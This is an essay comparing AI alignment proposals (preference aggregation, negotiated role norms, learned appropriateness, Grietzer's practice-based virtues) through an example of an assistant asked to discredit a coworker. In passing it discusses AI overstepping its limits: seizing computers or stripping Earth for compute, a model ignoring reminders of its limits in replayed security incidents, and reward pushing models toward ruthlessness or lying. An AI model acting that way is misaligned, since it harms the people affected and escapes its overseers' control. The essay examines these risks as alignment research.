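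To show that this would also be safer, Wolfendale needs a reason to expect artificial persons to choose well. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, calls for a positive argument from anyone who thinks a clever AI would discover the right morality. According to Newson, Wolfendale argues that whatever we want, something must matter, and that we should therefore care about our own freedom and other people's. But an artificial tyrant could agree that something must matter and care only about its own freedom. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only what persons should care about, and human beings, who are persons, often fail to do what they should.

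Newson objects that this gives free beings a final goal after all, which is to keep revising their goals. She thinks a demand to maximize freedom only renames what older theories call the good. This would be embarrassing for Wolfendale, who criticizes maximization and admits that his position resembles utilitarianism. However, "maximise" is Newson's word. In the passage she quotes, he writes of caring about freedom and promoting it, which someone can do without ranking every outcome by how much freedom it contains.

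Newson's political example is harder for Wolfendale. He supports access to hormones and surgery for people who want to change their sex characteristics. Newson thinks the best reason to support this access is that it reduces distress and makes society more equal, not simply that it gives people more freedom. Software that makes pornographic images of real people also gives its users more freedom. Wolfendale could answer that it takes freedom away from the people in the images, but then "freedom" has to include dignity and safety, and Newson's complaint about renaming the good seems justified.

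An artificial person would need values like these too. Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AI made a model much more likely to choose well, and a system that revised everything it had inherited might lose that advantage. Wolfendale accepts that nobody can choose all their priorities at once, and that without the influence of biology and society we would have no reasons to choose anything. His artificial persons would therefore depend on a good inheritance, which developers are trying to provide through character training.

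They would also be hard to treat as equals. Newson takes his theory to imply that an artificial general intelligence would be as autonomous as any human and many times more powerful. People can hold one another to their commitments partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and parents have years to teach a child before she is as strong as they are. An artificial person that could run as thousands of copies might keep its word, but nobody could make it do so. If Dale and Saad are right that such a system may have rights, developers also could not freely retrain it to correct its values. They would have to make sure its values were good enough before giving it the power or the standing of a person.

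## Alignment proposals that start from practices and norms

Several alignment proposals aim to give an ordinary assistant good values without treating it as a utility maximizer or making it a person. The following example shows how they differ. Maya and Tom are competing for a promotion. Maya knows that Tom's last project was late because the client changed its mind, but she asks her AI assistant to draft a note to their manager hinting that Tom was to blame.

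An assistant that only satisfies Maya's preferences will write the most effective hint it can. To take other people into account, a designer could have it maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose the weights are equal and the note would raise Maya's utility by 6, lower Tom's by 4, and affect nobody else. The total would rise by 2, so the assistant would write the note. If Tom would lose 8 instead, it would refuse. The fact that the hint is false matters only if it affects somebody's utility.

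The economist John Harsanyi proved that an AI must use a sum like this if it and all the people involved satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and share the same beliefs, and if the AI prefers whatever all those people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the starting point because people's preferences have gaps, change, and depend on values that a ranking leaves out. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) adds that people's goals can be manipulated. An assistant could satisfy Maya by talking her out of wanting the promotion, and the difference between advising and manipulating her is very hard to define.

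### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants. When she cannot compare her options, it helps her understand them without pretending that one is best. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and refuse a direct request to do harm. It would probably decline to write Maya's hint and offer to describe her own achievements.

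This approach is closer to existing practice than it sounds. Developers who train models on human ratings usually ask raters whether a reply is harmful or follows the instructions, though they often describe the training as learning people's preferences. A rater who enjoys a cruel joke can still mark it as harmful, so the ratings are evidence about a standard rather than the rater's own preferences. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point by comparing raters to jurors, who apply a rule they have been given, rather than to voters.

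If so, averaging the ratings can be a mistake. When most raters miss an antisemitic phrase, a model trained on the average learns to treat the phrase as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to raters who would be affected by the harm, partly because these raters are likely to know more about it.

The people each system affects would negotiate its standards. Maya and Tom may never agree on how to rank every outcome, but they could agree that assistants should not help anyone mislead a manager.

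This proposal does not depend on the social theory of intelligence being true. People negotiate the standards, and the model only has to learn them and apply them reliably. Someone who thinks models merely imitate reasoning could support the proposal, and so could someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis.

### Learning what is appropriate

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start by proposing that people usually decide what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. Someone arriving at a funeral, for example, chooses a greeting by drawing on what people like her do in such situations, rather than by calculating the value of each option. On this theory, a norm exists when a community has a customary way of approving or disapproving of some behaviour. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, and others are hard to put into words, such as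 how close to stand to a stranger.

They think this explains behaviour that is puzzling if people mainly pursue rewards. Chilli plants evolved a chemical that causes pain in mammals, yet people in many cultures learn to enjoy it. A decision theorist can assign a high utility to eating chillies, but that does not explain how people came to like them.

The theory also changes the aim of alignment. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Leibo and colleagues doubt that these changes would produce agreement. They think courts, legislatures and manners hold societies together despite deep disagreements, so they would rather design AI to help people live with their differences.

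They propose that one company supply a base model with fundamental safeguards, and that communities adapt copies of it. Swearing could be allowed in a copy for comedy writers but not in one for a nursery school. Each copy would keep learning from members' approval and disapproval of it and of one another. Local knowledge matters because the same words can be an insult in one group and a sign of affection in another. For example, software for detecting abuse often gives high toxicity scores to drag queens' playful insults to their friends.

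Leibo and colleagues are optimistic about what language models have already learned. AI safety researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. A language model can tell the difference, so its owner can tell it to behave like a human cleaner. They expect failures to resemble forgetting a role rather than indifference to side effects. But they wrote this before long reinforcement learning became a standard part of training. When Anthropic replayed the security incidents of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 often failed to follow a recent reminder of its limits, so including the norm in its context did not reliably make it comply.

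Unlike Brandom's, their social theory identifies norms with patterns of approval and disapproval. Hattiangadi argued that such patterns cannot determine which rule people are following. An engineer can ignore that problem as long as the model extends the pattern as people would. But the difference from Brandom's theory matters in practice when a whole community approves of something bad. Brandom's chemists can discover that their own commitments conflict, whereas a model that learns only what its community approves of has no reason to object.

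### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer goes further and argues that rational people do not have final goals, and that rational AI should not either. He thinks people act rationally by taking part in practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice includes actions, habits, resources and standards for judging what people do, which help sustain and develop one another. His formula for caring about a practice is "promote x x-ingly". Someone devoted to mathematics promotes it by doing good mathematics, and someone devoted to peace promotes it peacefully.

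Grietzer's main example comes from Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities, such as an elegant proof, a clear explanation or a strong theorem, and observes that work with one of them tends to lead to later work with others. He adds that the best results belong to a larger story. Grietzer infers that good mathematics is both the aim and the means, in that an excellent result builds on earlier ones and makes further ones more likely.

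For this to work, doing the best mathematics one can must also be roughly the most effective mathematical action for bringing about more good mathematics. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. It can fail in odd cases, such as when a billionaire promises $100 billion to mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division. The long division would then help the field more than a beautiful theorem would. Normally, though, a mathematician does not have to choose between doing good work and helping the field.

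This also changes how an agent reflects on its values. A maximizer that learns how useful quantum physics is for technology may decide that physics matters only as a means to technology. Grietzer instead treats that usefulness as evidence that physics is worth pursuing for its own sake, because it shows that physics is part of a thriving whole.

Restricting scientists to good research when they promote their theories also lets other scientists find the mistakes. If every scientist used whatever means worked best, including fraud and bribery, false theories with ruthless supporters would do well. An AI that promoted science scientifically would therefore submit its own view of where science should go to other people's judgment. This is close to Brandom's account of judges, whose rulings depend on what later judges make of them.

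### Where a practice stops

Grietzer thinks an AI that loved mathematics as a practice might have no reason to seize the world's computers, because seizing computers is not mathematics and the AI would care about influencing the future only through mathematical work. But he admits that the boundary is hard to draw, since doing mathematics requires some actions that are not themselves mathematics. A mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office and may buy amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI might open a programming tool or search for new papers.

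Grietzer therefore adds support practices, which maintain other practices from outside. A couples therapist helps a marriage without being part of it, and therapy has its own standards. However, a therapist can serve one couple at everyone else's expense. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that strips the Earth for computing power to give a couple better advice, which nothing in the practice of therapy clearly forbids.

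His solution is to treat virtues such as honesty and kindness as practices that apply to everything an agent does. The therapist must do its work kindly, including towards people on Earth. For a virtue x, he describes the agent's choice of an action a with a sum of two functions, which we can write as

V(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected x-ness of the agent's later actions, given a)

Both functions have an upper limit, and g's is lower. Suppose x is honesty, f ranges from 0 to 10, and g ranges from 0 to 2. The table compares three possible actions for the agent.

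| Action | f | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fully honest answer | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Tell a serious lie that would secure a century of honest conduct | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Leave out a minor detail and gain much better chances to be honest later | 8.6 | 1.8 | 10.4 |

The agent leaves out the detail but would never tell the serious lie, because no future benefit can add more than 2. An agent that maximized total honesty over its life would tell the lie if the benefit were large enough.

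The formula is a utility function, and Grietzer accepts that anyone can describe such agents as maximizers. Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour can be described this way. Grietzer gives up the idea that an agent values outcomes separately from the actions that produce them. Carlsmith likewise thinks safety depends more on motives that make an AI reject harmful actions than on its long-term aims.

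The rule limits the size of each compromise but not the number of compromises. It also restrains an agent only in the respects that x covers. If x is honesty, for example, a perfectly honest agent could still seize power openly. A safe agent would need several virtues that work together, and Grietzer defers the question of their unity. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs* (2025) examines whether an AI with virtues would still want to take over the world unless its virtues were of a very specific kind. A loyal assistant, for instance, could want power to protect its user.

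Virtues are also vague. Most people admire honour, but duellists killed each other for it. Kindness does not settle how much an assistant owes its user and how much it owes strangers. A clever agent could use this vagueness to excuse its own conduct, for example by deciding that an opponent's broken promise justifies an attack.

A commenter on *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents* argues that a virtue describes how an agent behaves but does not motivate it, so a programmer who wanted a loyal machine would have to write code for each situation a loyal friend might face. This is less of a problem for language models, because character training uses examples and the model generalizes from them to new situations, though not always as its developers hope.

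### Is this kind of agency natural for a machine?

Grietzer expects practice-based agents to be stable because training and competition strengthen whatever succeeds. He imagines a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and increases the police budget whenever the police report finding an enemy. The police learn to find enemies, and may eventually threaten the democracy they were meant to protect. A government that promotes democracy by democratic means strengthens the habits it wants to keep. Similarly, an AI that pursues a goal by any means could develop internal processes with aims of their own. If an AI tries to act honestly, the same standard applies to each of its internal processes.

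A Substack commenter on Grietzer's essay objects that he never asks what is natural for a machine. If machines are by nature optimizers, his formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If they have another kind of excellence, he has to explain what it is and why it would resemble human virtue. The commenter adds that training machines to follow human norms imposes an outside standard on them, which is what Grietzer warns against doing to a practice.

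Grietzer's best answer is that by a "natural" form of agency he means one that is stable, easy to learn and a workable target for training. Whether a form of agency meets this description depends on the structure of a value, not on the essence of machines. If honest actions make further honest actions easier, training can build on that in any kind of system. A language model also starts from the writing of people who take part in practices, so it does not have to discover honesty by itself.

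This answer shows that the proposal could work, but not that training will produce such agents. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, a shorter statement of the same idea, leaves open whether ordinary reinforcement would lead to the rule with two limited functions. It suggests that this outcome may require special features of human minds and the human world.

The argument from stability also applies to bad values. Wealth helps people acquire more wealth, and intimidation can make further intimidation easier. Both patterns sustain themselves at least as well as kindness does. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread too. A value may need to be self-sustaining to survive training, but this does not distinguish good values from bad ones.

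In his Manifund funding proposal, *Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*, Grietzer planned to begin testing his claims and turn them into guidelines for training language models. In an undated progress update, he reported refining the theory with criticism from experts in decision theory, and listed designing experiments as a later step. One useful experiment would offer a model the chance to tell a serious lie that would make later models more honest. Researchers could raise the promised benefit from ten extra honest answers to ten million. A model that maximizes honesty should eventually lie, while one that follows Grietzer's rule should not. To rule out that the model is simply following a ban on lying, they could also check whether it accepts small losses of candour and looks for honest ways to encourage honesty.

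### What each design does for Maya

Suppose Maya makes a second request. Tom missed a different deadline through his own fault, and she wants to tell the manager. The table shows what each design would probably do.

| Basis of the design | False hint about the late project | True report of the missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's preferences | Writes it | Writes it |
| Everyone's preferences, weighted equally | Writes it if the total gain exceeds the total loss | Applies the same test |
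| Norms learned from her office | Writes it if colleagues accept such hints | Writes it unless colleagues disapprove of reporting one another |
| Norms agreed for assistants | Refuses, and offers to describe her own work | Writes it and keeps to the facts |
| Support for her work, done honestly and kindly | Refuses, and helps her make an honest case | Helps if the manager needs to know, and suggests talking to Tom first |

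The last two designs behave alike here, but for different reasons. Suppose Maya says she will end backstabbing in the office once she is promoted. An assistant with agreed norms would check whether those norms allow an exception. Grietzer's assistant would weigh the future honesty she promises, but only up to a fixed limit, so it would still refuse. Its refusal depends on honesty and kindness, since the practice of helping Maya with her career would not be enough to make it refuse.

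### When the norms are bad or people disagree

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can be bad. They note that many societies considered slavery appropriate, and that women in their own culture end up doing more of the thankless tasks at work. A model that learned from such an office might ask a woman to take the minutes every time. An extremist network could instruct its copy of the model to deny the Holocaust. The supplier of the base model could forbid this, but Leibo and colleagues see no general rule for when a powerful company should overrule a community.

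Negotiated standards give the women in the office a way to object, provided they have a real say in the negotiation. People in a practice can also correct it, as researchers do when they expose a scientific fraud. But duelling was also a practice with its own standards of excellence. To criticize it, Grietzer would have to appeal to kindness or another virtue from outside the practice, and duellists could reply that honour matters more.

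When communities disagree, Leibo and colleagues would let each have its own model and let people move to a community they like. This works less well if people cannot easily leave, or if the models affect outsiders such as Tom, who never chose the norms of Maya's assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use norms people would hypothetically agree on, or let groups run separate systems where outsiders lose little. Where one group's system seriously harms another group, they hope the groups will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Grietzer relies on virtues such as kindness to keep different practices in harmony, which helps only as far as people agree on what kindness requires.

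### What reward does to norms

Reward training poses a problem for all three proposals, because a model may learn to earn approval without learning the norm behind it. In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive messages. To prevent a repeat, Leibo and colleagues propose that a model judge which users are reliable guides to a norm, and that each new norm be tested before the model acts on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is acceptable for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, but will not work for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life.

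Grietzer would reward virtuous actions directly, with an upper limit on the total reward. He adds that for every skill developers want, the model must have some way to keep improving without becoming less virtuous. For example, the most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a kind one can still learn many ways to manage better.

Training will not necessarily follow such a path, even though it exists. If kind methods finish 90 per cent of projects on time and ruthless ones finish 95 per cent, a reward for finishing on time favours the ruthless methods. Developers would have to give kindness enough extra reward to outweigh this difference, using a grader that can distinguish kindness from a polite tone. Anthropic improved one habit in this way by rewarding models for accepting failure on impossible training tasks, but this does not show that a model would stay honest when lying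 earned more reward.
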